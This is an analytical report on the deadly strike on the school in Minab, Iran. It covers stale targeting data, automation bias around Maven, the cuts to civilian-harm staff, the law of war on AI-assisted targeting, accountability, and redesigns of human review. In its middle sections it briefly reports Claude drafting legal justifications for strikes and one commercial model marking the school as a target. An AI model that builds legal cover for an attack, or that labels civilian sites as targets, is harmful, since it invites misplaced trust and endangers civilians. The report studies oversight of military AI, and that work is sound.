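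Staff to do this work were scarce. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, calls targeting a moribund career field that declined while the military focused on counterterrorism. He says that by 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs.

In 2020 the Government Accountability Office found that MIDB could not meet current needs. Its more automated successor, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years late. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as the authority for both target lists and no-strike lists. If the database included the Minab school only as part of a naval base, the same error would have put the building on the target list and kept it off the no-strike list, so a reviewer who compared the two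 would have found no conflict.

### The note of 2019

In 2019, an analyst examining possible future targets in Iran noticed that the site had changed and wrote remarks about it in a digital tool for commenting on imagery. That tool was not connected to MIDB, so the remarks never reached the commanders. The New York Times had reported earlier that an analyst recognised the building as a probable school and told one other person.

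Either of those two people could have asked the Defense Intelligence Agency to change the entry, but they would first have had to notice that it was still wrong. Someone who files a remark in an official tool may reasonably assume that somebody will read it. Whoever ran the tool could have sent its remarks to the database's staff every week, even by email. People familiar with the systems told Bloomberg that at least two databases for imagery remarks have historically lacked this link and that the problem continues.

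Other analysts reviewed the building several more times in later years without updating the entry. They needed to see the 2019 remark beside the pictures. Israel's targeting staff lost similar information when they threw away intelligence on buildings that analysts had ruled out.

### Days to approve a thousand targets

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. Talks with Iran had just collapsed, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in a few days.

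Laurie Blank, a special counsel to the Pentagon's general counsel from 2022 to 2024, thinks there is less excuse for haste when targets are planned in advance than when forces are under attack. She points out in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* that the United States was starting this war by choice. The president could have set a later date, and Hegseth or Cooper could have asked for one or proposed a shorter target list. To make that case, they needed to know how many files on the list were years out of date.

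*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises CNN's report that the target-development platform had built-in alerts telling staff to re-verify old information. CNN's three sources said that senior commanders approved strikes despite the alerts, and two of them said the reason was "expediency". "It was obviously old info," one source said. If this is accurate, it is the most serious failure in the sequence, because these commanders had a warning and the authority to stop the strike.

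The alerts may not have helped much, though. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, so many entries probably carried the same warning. A commander who took every alert seriously would have had to postpone a large part of the attack. A commander could have acted in an afternoon on a list of only the old entries with houses, schools or clinics within a few hundred yards.

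Analysts did refresh some of the files. They started with mobile missile sites and aircraft that threatened American forces and put fixed sites in a lower tier, according to IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'*. That order makes sense for winning a battle, since a launcher may drive away within the hour and a building will stay where it is. But a building can change its use without moving. Suppose that one military site in 500 turns civilian each year. After ten years the share that has changed is

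1 − 0.998¹⁰ ≈ 0.02

so a list of 1,000 fixed sites with ten-year-old files would include about 20 places where civilians now live, work or study.

Checking the sites would have been quick compared with the effort for North Korea. At ten minutes each, 1,000 sites would take 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for each of 20 analysts. Sites that looked odd would take longer, and the estimate assumes that recent images exist. They did for Minab, where imagery from December 2025 showed dozens of people in the school's courtyard.

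### Reviewers who shared one source

Planners loaded the site into Maven with the other candidates, and it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. People still had to check it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers usually look over planned targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they see an anomaly, they can ask for computer-vision software to mark changes between old and new satellite images. It isn't clear whether anyone asked for that at Minab.

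Reviewers needed current imagery to notice an anomaly, but The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using imagery that nobody had updated in seven years. The age of the imagery does not fully explain why they missed the school, because the pictures would date from about 2019, when the wall was up, the pitch was painted and another analyst had already noticed the changes. NDTV says the imagery did not show the school. The pictures may have been older than reported or too coarse, or reviewers who expected a naval facility may have seen the changes and taken them for part of one. Newer pictures would solve the first two problems but might not solve the third.

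The targeteers, lawyers and commanders who reviewed the target next mostly relied on the same database entry. According to The New Indian Express, officials familiar with the inquiry said that confidence in the military label remained high at every stage. That confidence was weak evidence that the label was correct. If five reviewers work from separate evidence and each catches a wrong label half the time, all five will miss it about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). If they all rely on one database entry, they succeed or fail together and miss it half the time.

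The legal adviser could have asked when someone last confirmed what the building was and then advised against the target, but would have needed to see the date on the file. Software may have made the adviser less likely to ask. Military Times reports that Claude, running inside Maven, drafted legal justifications for strikes. No public account establishes that it did so for Minab, but a draft based on the old entry would have repeated the error in legal language.

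Cooper, as the commander, also had the option of asking the intelligence agencies to vet the target. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping this for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it started formal vetting. If it did, the agencies that held the pictures must also have missed the school, or abstained.

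### The review that did not happen

Civilian-harm specialists map who lives and works around a site, estimate how many non-combatants are present and look for less dangerous ways to strike. The Biden administration built up these teams after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Their reviews were never mandatory but had become routine.

Hegseth dismantled most of the programme. Bloomberg's sources say the teams lost roughly 90 percent of their staff, leaving fewer than 20, and that Centcom's own team shrank from ten people to one. Former personnel told ProPublica that about 200 people had once worked on the mission, including roughly 30 at a central office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Centcom later restored a handful of the posts.

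No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this to the staff cuts and to a separate decision to leave the group out of planning and operations, so rehiring the nine people would not have been enough. Someone in Centcom's leadership would also have had to invite them, and they would then have needed the site's coordinates and a map.

The officials were unsure whether a review would have raised questions about the site, but it probably had a better chance of doing so than any other late check. A specialist mapping civilians around a base in a town of about 76,000 people has reason to look for schools, whatever is in the target file, and this school had a website. Even a specialist who believed the building itself was military might have asked for the base to be attacked at night, when children would have been at home.

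### What staff expected from Maven

According to the officials, some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. Palantir denies that it was responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and says there is no evidence that its software was to blame.

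Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them. Former senior officers now work for Palantir inside Centcom's headquarters in Tampa, keeping the software running. These former officers or Centcom's own trainers could have told the staff which checks Maven did not make, but only if they knew what the staff believed about it.

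This looks like automation bias, in which people who think a machine has already checked a file see no reason to check it themselves. Nobody needed to be lazy or careless for it to happen. If Maven combined more than 150 sources on one screen and showed no warning beside a target, a tired analyst could easily assume that someone or something had checked the file.

CNN reported that the databases contained alerts about old information, but it is not publicly known whether Maven displayed them. If it did not, staff were relying on a warning that stayed in another system. If it did, they were partly right to expect a warning, but people overrode the one they had been counting on. A log of what appeared on the screen for this target would show which happened.

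### Human error or too much trust in software?

Early accounts pointed to human error. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that officials thought the strike reflected a common and sometimes devastating wartime mistake. A week later Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite pictures to build target lists. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that it was "almost definitely" an attack on given coordinates and that the main problem was how close the base was to the school.

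Later reporting supports much of this. The wrong label predated the war by years, and the analyst's note got lost in 2019. There is no evidence that a detector mistook the school for something else or that a chatbot invented a naval base.

Albergotti goes further, saying that AI would be unlikely to make this error because it can examine far more images and public records than people can. Software that compared images or searched the web might well have found the school, but nobody had set Maven up to do either. When Vals AI later gave commercial models satellite photographs of Minab, one marked the school as a target in most of its responses, although others never did. Albergotti's article appeared before the public knew about the unheeded alerts or what staff expected from Maven.

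Others take the opposite view and emphasize speed. Defense One (2026) argued in March that Maven let targeting move faster than people could validate each step. Before the attack on Iran, much of the preparation of target lists took staff several minutes instead of the hours it had once taken. The historian Kevin Baker, in a Guardian article quoted by techyes (2026), wrote that "A chatbot did not kill those children", and blamed both the people who failed to update a database and those who built a system fast enough to make the failure lethal.

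Neither speed nor stale data alone can explain why no one stopped the strike. Analysts had reviewed the building several times in quieter years and left the entry alone, so more hours spent reading the same file in February might have changed nothing. Old entries had sat in the database for years without leading to any deaths. They became dangerous when commanders decided to act on a thousand files at once and staff believed that software was checking them.

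The two readings are therefore compatible. The strike required both a wrong label and a process that let it through, and correcting either would probably have saved the school. The readings conflict only when someone uses one to excuse the party that the other blames, as when Palantir's supporters treat bad data as proof that its product played no part, or when critics describe the strike as a machine's decision. Both sides could accept the account former officials gave in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), that AI-supported systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

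It is unclear whether Maven made the error more likely than a manual process with the same deadline would have. Staff compiling the list by hand in a few days would have had even less time for each target and no software to rely on. But without Maven, planners could hardly have offered the administration a thousand targets for the first day, and a smaller list might have left Minab for later. Cooper's headquarters could test this by giving the same old files to two groups of reviewers, one with Maven and one without, and counting the wrong labels each group finds.

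Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision at Minab. Nobody has offered evidence against that. The investigators' findings concern the information that person and the earlier reviewers had when they approved the strike.

### New checks after the strike

After the strike, Palantir built tools into Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence, look for facts that would disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies. Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes, according to The Yeshiva World. Some help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, and others add more public information about the surroundings. Staff must also now do more to refresh planned targets before a strike.

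These tools would probably have caught the error at Minab, since comparing the target with an online map or a list of schools might have been enough. It is unknown how well they work in general, because the phrase "some anomalies" does not give a rate. Centcom could measure this by running the tools on the February target list with the old files, then counting how many known errors they find and how many sound targets they wrongly flag.

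Officials concede that Maven can't correct the authoritative databases. When the software flags a school, a person has to change the entry in MIDB, or the next staff to use it will get the same wrong label. The analyst in 2019 had the same problem without any software involved.

The improvement also carries a risk. Centcom's staff trusted Maven to check for stale data before it had tools for the job, and now they have better grounds to. If a list contains 20 converted sites and the tools find 18, the other two will go to reviewers who have good reason to think they have already been checked. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is using AI in place of the civilian harm reduction staff it cut, who would have been the most likely to look for those two sites.

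Learning from the strike has been slow in other ways. After a notable strike, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, almost always carry out the third stage of a damage assessment, a review of all the imagery and intelligence. Cohen reported that by early July nobody had ordered that stage for Minab. A US official said the outside investigation was meant to replace it, because bodies that had a role in the strike should not assess it. That concern is reasonable, since the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the old intelligence.

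Cohen's sources gave a less flattering reason. The year before, the agency's third-stage review of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" them, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. The sources also said that Centcom had shared what investigators learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, while other commanders who could have used it were still choosing targets in Iran.

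## What does the law require of the people in the chain, and who answers for a wrong strike?

The officers who approved the Minab target, like those still choosing targets in Iran months later, had legal duties toward the people who lived and worked nearby. The main duties are in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on protecting civilians in wars between states. By April 2010, 169 states had accepted it, according to the official text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the treaty, but both accept its core duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the relevant treaty.

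### Duties before an attack

Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objectives. Civilians who join the fighting lose their protection for as long as they take part. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A database entry from 2013 therefore can't establish whether a building is a military objective in 2026. Attackers who are unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one, and if they are unsure whether a school or a house is in military use, they must presume it is not. Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks, including any not directed at a specific military objective.

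Proportionality limits attacks on lawful targets. Article 51 bans an attack when the attacker can expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so the actual death toll does not by itself determine whether a strike was lawful.

The duty to take precautions in Article 57 is the most relevant to software. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. Planners, commanders and crew must all cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent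 that the target is not a military objective, because that duty is not limited to those who plan or decide on the attack.

### What a reviewer may take from a model

None of these rules sets a numerical threshold, and a confidence score of 0.93 does not make a farm shed a military objective. The duty to verify applies to each attack, so knowing a list's overall precision does not satisfy it. If a staff knows that 90 of 100 nominations are correct and approves all 100 on that basis, it attacks ten people or buildings it has no right to attack, without having tried to identify them.

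The law does not demand certainty, however. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that commanders must base their decisions on their assessment of the information from all sources reasonably available to them at the time. Britain also takes the rule on doubt to apply only when substantial doubt remains after that assessment. This reading is lenient, but it still counts against an analyst who read only the score when they could have opened the other 40 pictures of the farm. Algeria declared, in a text reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual-property agency, that what is "feasible" depends on the circumstances, information and means available at the time.

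Better software can therefore make the duty stricter. Few staffs in 1991 could have compared old and new satellite images of a thousand sites in a day. If a headquarters now has a program that does this, the comparison is feasible, and the headquarters would find it hard to defend skipping it.

It is less clear whether a commander can plead a shortage of time that he created. In his favour, feasibility takes account of military considerations, and hitting a thousand sites before the enemy can react has military value. But Article 57 contains no exception for long target lists, and the staff was short of time only because someone had accepted the list and the date. The answer probably varies by target. A crew that sees a launcher preparing to fire may have only seconds and can do little more than look. A strike on a building that has stood in the same place for ten years can usually wait a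 day, unless the delay would lose a specific advantage.

"Those who plan or decide" plainly includes the approving officer and the staff who develop the target, but probably not an annotator who labelled lorries a year earlier. This gap matters because only others can catch the annotator's mistake, and they may not know such a mistake is possible.

### Can software weigh proportionality?

Before the November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, the UN human rights office questioned whether machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Proportionality is the clearest example, and the easiest way to follow the argument that nobody can compute it is to try computing it.

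A program could approve a strike whenever

expected civilian harm < *k* × military advantage

where *k* is the amount of civilian harm that one unit of military advantage can justify. Engineers can estimate the left-hand side from blast models and population data, although a bad census will spoil the estimate.

They have no comparable way to measure the advantage. Suppose the shed does hold rockets and a strike would kill four farm workers. Destroying the rockets achieves a great deal if the enemy means to fire them tomorrow at a port crowded with refugees, but very little if the two sides will sign a truce tonight. The advantage depends on the commander's plans and on guesses about the enemy's, which no sensor records.

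A programmer who sets the number *k* makes a moral and legal judgment for every future strike, before anyone knows what the strike is for. Israeli officers described a similar allowance to +972 Magazine, saying that up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths were acceptable for one junior militant. An allowance like this skips the comparison the treaty requires for each attack.

If engineers learned *k* from past decisions, it would reflect what commanders accepted, which may not have been lawful. For example, if officers had accepted 20 deaths, a model trained on their decisions would recommend accepting 20 deaths.

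In law, the staff must verify that the shed is a military objective before they weigh the workers' lives against the military advantage. If there is an 80 percent chance that the shed is a rocket store, a program also can't replace that verification by counting 80 percent of the advantage.

Even if software estimates the harm from a strike, someone must still decide whether that harm is excessive. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. To apply that test, a court needs a person who can explain what the attack was meant to achieve. People who want more automation can reply that human judgment of proportionality is also poor. Two officers may weigh the same four deaths differently, and the same officer may weigh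 them differently after a night without sleep. Armed forces have also long used numbers in these decisions. American headquarters, for example, have set a casualty figure above which a more senior officer must approve the strike. These are good reasons to let software estimate harm and flag requests that are out of line with a commander's earlier decisions.

### Legal review of new software

Article 36 requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has no treaty duty to do this, but Pentagon policy requires legal review of new weapons.

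A missile that finds its own target clearly needs a legal review, but it is less clear whether Lavender or Maven does. Neither can damage anything by itself, so a state could treat them as ordinary software. But "method of warfare" is a broad phrase, and an army that draws its targets from a machine's ranking has changed how it fights. The broader reading is also more useful, because a scoring system's worst errors occur before any weapon is involved.

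A reviewing lawyer would need error rates for each terrain, season and type of target, which testers often don't have. Retraining a detector can make the legal opinion out of date, along with the test results. The lawyer could specify in advance which changes require a new opinion, such as a new region, a new class of target or a lower threshold. Outsiders cannot tell how often lawyers do this, since the Protocol does not oblige states to publish their reviews.

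### The American directive

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, *DoDD 3000.09*, was first issued in 2012, and the current version dates from 25 January 2023. Its central rule is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must act with appropriate care and within the law of war, according to the announcement on the Department of War's website. The weapon must also have performed reliably under realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

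War on the Rocks points out that the Directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, though it is often mistaken for a ban. It also does not require a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no fixed level of human judgment suits every situation. For example, an anti-missile gun on a ship may need only one decision, to switch it on, while a strike in a city may need a decision for each target.

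Flexibility is sensible for a policy that covers both, but it makes violations hard to identify. Human Rights Watch (2023) argued that the new version missed a chance to clear up ambiguity in the old one. American readings of the standard differ. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, takes it to mean in practice that commanders and operators must be able to understand, intervene in and override a system. The War on the Rocks article places human judgment before deployment, when someone authorises force. A drone that nobody can recall after launch could therefore satisfy the second reading but not the first.

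The Directive's scope is a bigger limitation for targeting software. It excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Maven Smart System proposes targets and passes on orders, but people and launchers do the rest, so the exclusion most naturally applies to it. A lawyer could argue that Maven and the launcher form a single weapon system once Maven sends the launcher an order. Even then, a commander who clicks "approve" would probably count as having exercised judgment.

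Oddly, this means a drone that picks out tanks by itself in an empty desert may need signatures from several senior officials, while a system that proposes a thousand people a day as bombing targets may need none.

### The Senate's draft, Britain and NATO

The Directive is department policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite. It was still the established American standard in mid-2026, when the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described an attempt to put similar wording into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill, finished on 10 June, would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

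A committee draft has no legal force until both chambers agree on a text and the president signs it, which in recent years has usually happened in December. If the provisions survive, the department could no longer abandon the standard on its own, but the word "appropriate" would be as flexible in a statute as in a directive. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" is weaker in one respect, because a force can always name a responsible commander, even one who had no way to spot a bad target. The draft covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so the provisions might apply to decision-support software, depending on which systems count as relevant.

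Australia's coalition partners use three different policy formulas based on the same law, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site. Britain's 2022 formula calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A 2024 British directive on dependable AI applies across the armed forces, so it also covers software that doesn't fire weapons. NATO's principles, adopted in 2021, call for appropriate judgment and care, clear human responsibility, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They are political commitments that no court enforces. NATO's operational command bought a version of Maven in 2025, so the alliance's principles now apply to much the same product that Central Command uses.

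| Rule | Legal force | Does it cover software that only proposes targets? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Binds its parties; the core duties bind all states | Yes, because attackers owe the duties whatever tools they use |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Probably not |
| Senate committee's 2027 draft | None unless enacted | Possibly |
| British policy | Government policy | The 2022 formula concerns weapons; the 2024 directive is wider |
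| NATO principles | Political commitment | Yes |
| Possible UN instrument | Undecided | Not on the definition now in use |

### The Geneva talks of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted them to reach a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate one. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the states instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

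About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can block a new measure. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had voted in a UN committee a month earlier for negotiating an instrument.

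Nakamitsu's description is fair by the standards of the previous decade, since the experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument and now have a deadline for finishing it. But the result will need the consent of the same states that opposed binding rules.

Even a strong treaty might have little effect on the systems in the best-known cases. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The ICRC wants to ban those that are unpredictable or directly target people. Lavender targeted people, but an officer approved each name, so it falls outside the definition, as does Maven. A treaty could cover such systems only if states agreed that a 20-second approval doesn't count as human intervention, which would require a standard for how good the intervention has to be.

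### Meaningful human control

In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group named after that article of the Protocol, proposed such a standard, arguing that people must keep "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Supporters of the standard generally want operators to have enough information about the target and its surroundings, weapons whose behaviour they can predict, and enough time to intervene. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and those that target people.

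Just Security lists "effective human control" and "appropriate human judgment" as alternatives to the phrase. The Pentagon classifies weapons as semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous or autonomous. The first category roughly corresponds to a human in the loop and the second to a human on the loop.

One objection to a "control" test is that ordinary weapons would fail a strict version of it. An artillery crew cannot steer a shell after firing it, and many older missiles fly to their coordinates without further orders. War on the Rocks argues that talk of a loop wrongly suggests continuous oversight in combat, which existing weapons don't have either. On this view, the law should focus on the judgment of the person who authorises force. Another objection is that a weapon that has to wait for a person's permission would be useless if an enemy jammed communications, as might happen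 in the Pacific.

These objections are strong against a rule that someone must supervise every weapon until impact, but weaker against a rule about the decision to attack, which is the kind a targeting staff needs. The Tomahawks at Minab went where planners had sent them, but the planners lacked current information about the building. People do not have meaningful control over a decision if they cannot know the fact that matters most to it.

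Military lawyers apply vague terms such as "excessive" and "feasible" every day, with the help of manuals, cases and argument. The phrase can therefore be vague without being unenforceable, despite what critics say, and it is no vaguer than "appropriate levels of human judgment." A better criticism is that every army could simply claim to meet the standard. More specific requirements, such as minimum review times or a measured catch rate, would be harder to claim falsely.

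### Commander, reviewer, developer, state

When a strike kills people it should not have, the law can hold a state responsible, punish individuals, or require compensation, each with different requirements. State responsibility is the easiest to establish because nobody has to prove that any particular officer meant harm. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation if the case demands it. This is difficult to enforce because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States sometimes pays bereaved families without admitting liability.

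Convicting someone requires proof of their state of mind. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew mistook it for a building the Taliban had seized. Central Command announced disciplinary measures against 16 people, including a general, but said the strike was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The Pentagon disciplined nobody for the 2021 Kabul drone strike.

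Commanders can be criminally responsible for unlawful attacks they order and for crimes their subordinates commit. The second kind, which lawyers call command or superior responsibility, applies if commanders knew of the crimes, or had information that should have told them, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish them. For states that have joined the International Criminal Court, the test for military commanders is whether they knew or should have known of the crimes.

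A reviewer who knowingly confirms a civilian as a fighter can be guilty of a war crime. A reviewer who makes an honest mistake in a 20-second check almost certainly is not, although a military court might still punish neglect of duty.

Developers are the furthest from legal consequences. To be criminally liable, an engineer would have to help with a crime knowingly, and building a mediocre detector doesn't meet that test. In American courts, a company that supplied military equipment can escape liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. The duty to warn matters most for targeting software. If a supplier knew that officers believed its platform checked for stale data when it didn't, a court might ask whether anyone had told them. No public evidence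 shows that Palantir knew of any such belief among Centcom's staff. A developer may also write limits into its contract, but a breach is between the two parties and gives victims no claim.

### Can a reviewer end up absorbing the blame?

Blame can fall on the person nearest an automated system, even if that person had little real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because it protects the system and its makers as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a crash.

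In a civilian example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during self-driving, and its software had failed to recognise the woman in time. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

A target reviewer could be in a similar position. The reviewer's name is on the approval, and the armed force has assured the public that a human decides. If the strike is wrong, the record will show that a human approved it. It may not show the threshold someone set months before, the number of approvals headquarters expected that day, or the rejected nominations the reviewer never saw. Under the conditions Sterz and colleagues propose, a person who lacked the relevant knowledge isn't morally responsible for preventing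 the harm, even if they had full authority to refuse.

Defenders of the present arrangements reply that command responsibility already covers the case. A commander answers for what the headquarters does, with or without software. The commander decided to use the model, accepted its threshold, assigned the reviewers and set the pace. A commander who assigns too few reviewers for anyone to verify a target may therefore have personally breached Article 57. On this view, the reviewer can't be made to take the blame for the commander's decisions.

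This explains well who had the duties, but it is less convincing about criminal punishment. Superior responsibility applies when a subordinate has committed a crime, and a reviewer who honestly misreads a screen has not committed one. A machine is not a subordinate in the legal sense and cannot commit a crime. If each person did an ordinary job on bad information, the doctrine does not apply, and prosecutors would have to show that the commander's own conduct was criminal. Armed forces can still relieve, demote or reprimand a commander without a crime, but only if they are willing to do so.

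The public record of wrong strikes does not show reviewers regularly taking the blame. Disciplinary measures after the Kunduz strike went as high as a general, while nobody was disciplined after the Kabul strike. In accounts of the Minab inquiry, responsibility is spread over so many small decisions that no single person is at fault. So far, it seems more common for nobody to be held responsible than for a reviewer to be made a scapegoat. Both problems have a common cause, since a force that keeps no record of who knew what cannot clear an innocent reviewer or identify a careless commander.

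### The UN mission's finding on Minab

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the Human Rights Council created in 2022, has tried to assign responsibility for the Minab strike. Its report, dated 14 September 2026, covers Iran's killing of protesters and two American strikes. According to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a UN News article, the main conclusions were that Iran's government committed crimes against humanity and that there are "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States committed war crimes. The mission interviewed 73 people inside and outside Iran and used satellite images, photographs, videos and expert advice, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*.

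The mission argued that the school was a civilian building and that its visible features would have shown this to anyone who checked. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports that the mission inferred that the strikes were aimed at the building from the repeated hits, which are hard to explain as one stray missile. According to the mission, American forces had not updated their databases or confirmed that the building was a military objective, and this "went beyond mere negligence". In its view, they knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The mission also cited remarks by President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth that dismissed practices for avoiding civilian harm. It found breaches of the duties of distinction and precaution, and reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed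 the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

The other strike, the same day, hit a sports centre in the city of Lamerd, killing and injuring 22 civilians, according to The Times of Israel. Here the mission objected to the weapon, which it believed was an American missile too imprecise for a populated area, whatever the target. Central Command had said in March that it launched no strikes into the city that day and that the missile in the footage looked more like an Iranian cruise missile. The mission cited weapons experts who disagreed.

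Some lawyers were not persuaded by the war crimes analysis of the UN fact-finding mission (IIFFM). An Opinio Juris post is titled *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

The breach of the duty to verify is the strongest part of the finding, because the school was easy to identify, the target was fixed, and the United States chose when to start the war. Whether the attack was "indiscriminate" is more debatable, because planners aimed at a specific building they believed was military. They either directed the attack at no military objective, since the school wasn't one, or made a precise attack on the wrong target.

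Recklessness is the most contestable step. It requires awareness of a risk, and the people in the chain knew different things. One analyst had noticed the change in 2019, commanders may have seen general warnings about old data, and the officer who gave final approval may have seen neither. Together, these facts show that the institution was careless, which is enough to make the state responsible, but a conviction would require that one person was aware of the risk and went ahead. Remarks by Trump and Hegseth are evidence of the attitude at the top, but don't show what an officer in Tampa knew about this building. CNN's report that commanders overrode alerts would matter much more if an alert turned out to be attached to the school's file.

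The mission is not a court and can't bring charges. National prosecutors or an international tribunal could use its evidence. But neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so that court would need Iran's consent or a referral from the Security Council, where Washington has a veto. The mission's standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" is also far lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

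Shalev's newsletter article *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. After the report came out, the White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. In the remarks quoted by The Times of Israel, she did not address why nobody had checked the building. The Pentagon would not comment on an outside body's report and said that its own investigation was still under way. According to Bloomberg, the general in charge of that investigation had handed in his findings five months earlier.

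## Can human review be redesigned so that it works?

Besides Palantir's new checking tools for Maven, some proposals would change who checks, in what order, and how many nominations each person handles. Armed forces have publicly tried few of these proposals, and most of the evidence comes from hospitals, laboratories and airports.

| Proposal | In targeting | In civilian work |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the whole system, not each target | In part: Aegis crews prepare settings before a voyage, and soldiers switched off a failing Maven algorithm | Common, usually alongside checks on single cases |
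| Let confidence scores and the commander's risk tolerance decide what people check | A published design, but no public trial | Reviewers often concentrate on doubtful cases |
| Use a second AI to attack each nomination | Palantir's new tools come closest | Little tested with human reviewers |
| Judge before seeing the machine's answer | No public trial | Experiments, including one with radiologists |
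| Plant false targets | No public trial | Routine in airport screening |
| Cap nominations per reviewer | No public trial | A legal limit in cervical screening |
| Log decisions | In part, in target folders | Routine in aviation |
| Train specialists and protect those who refuse | Training, yes; no public test of protection | Aviation protects people who report mistakes |

### Watching the whole system

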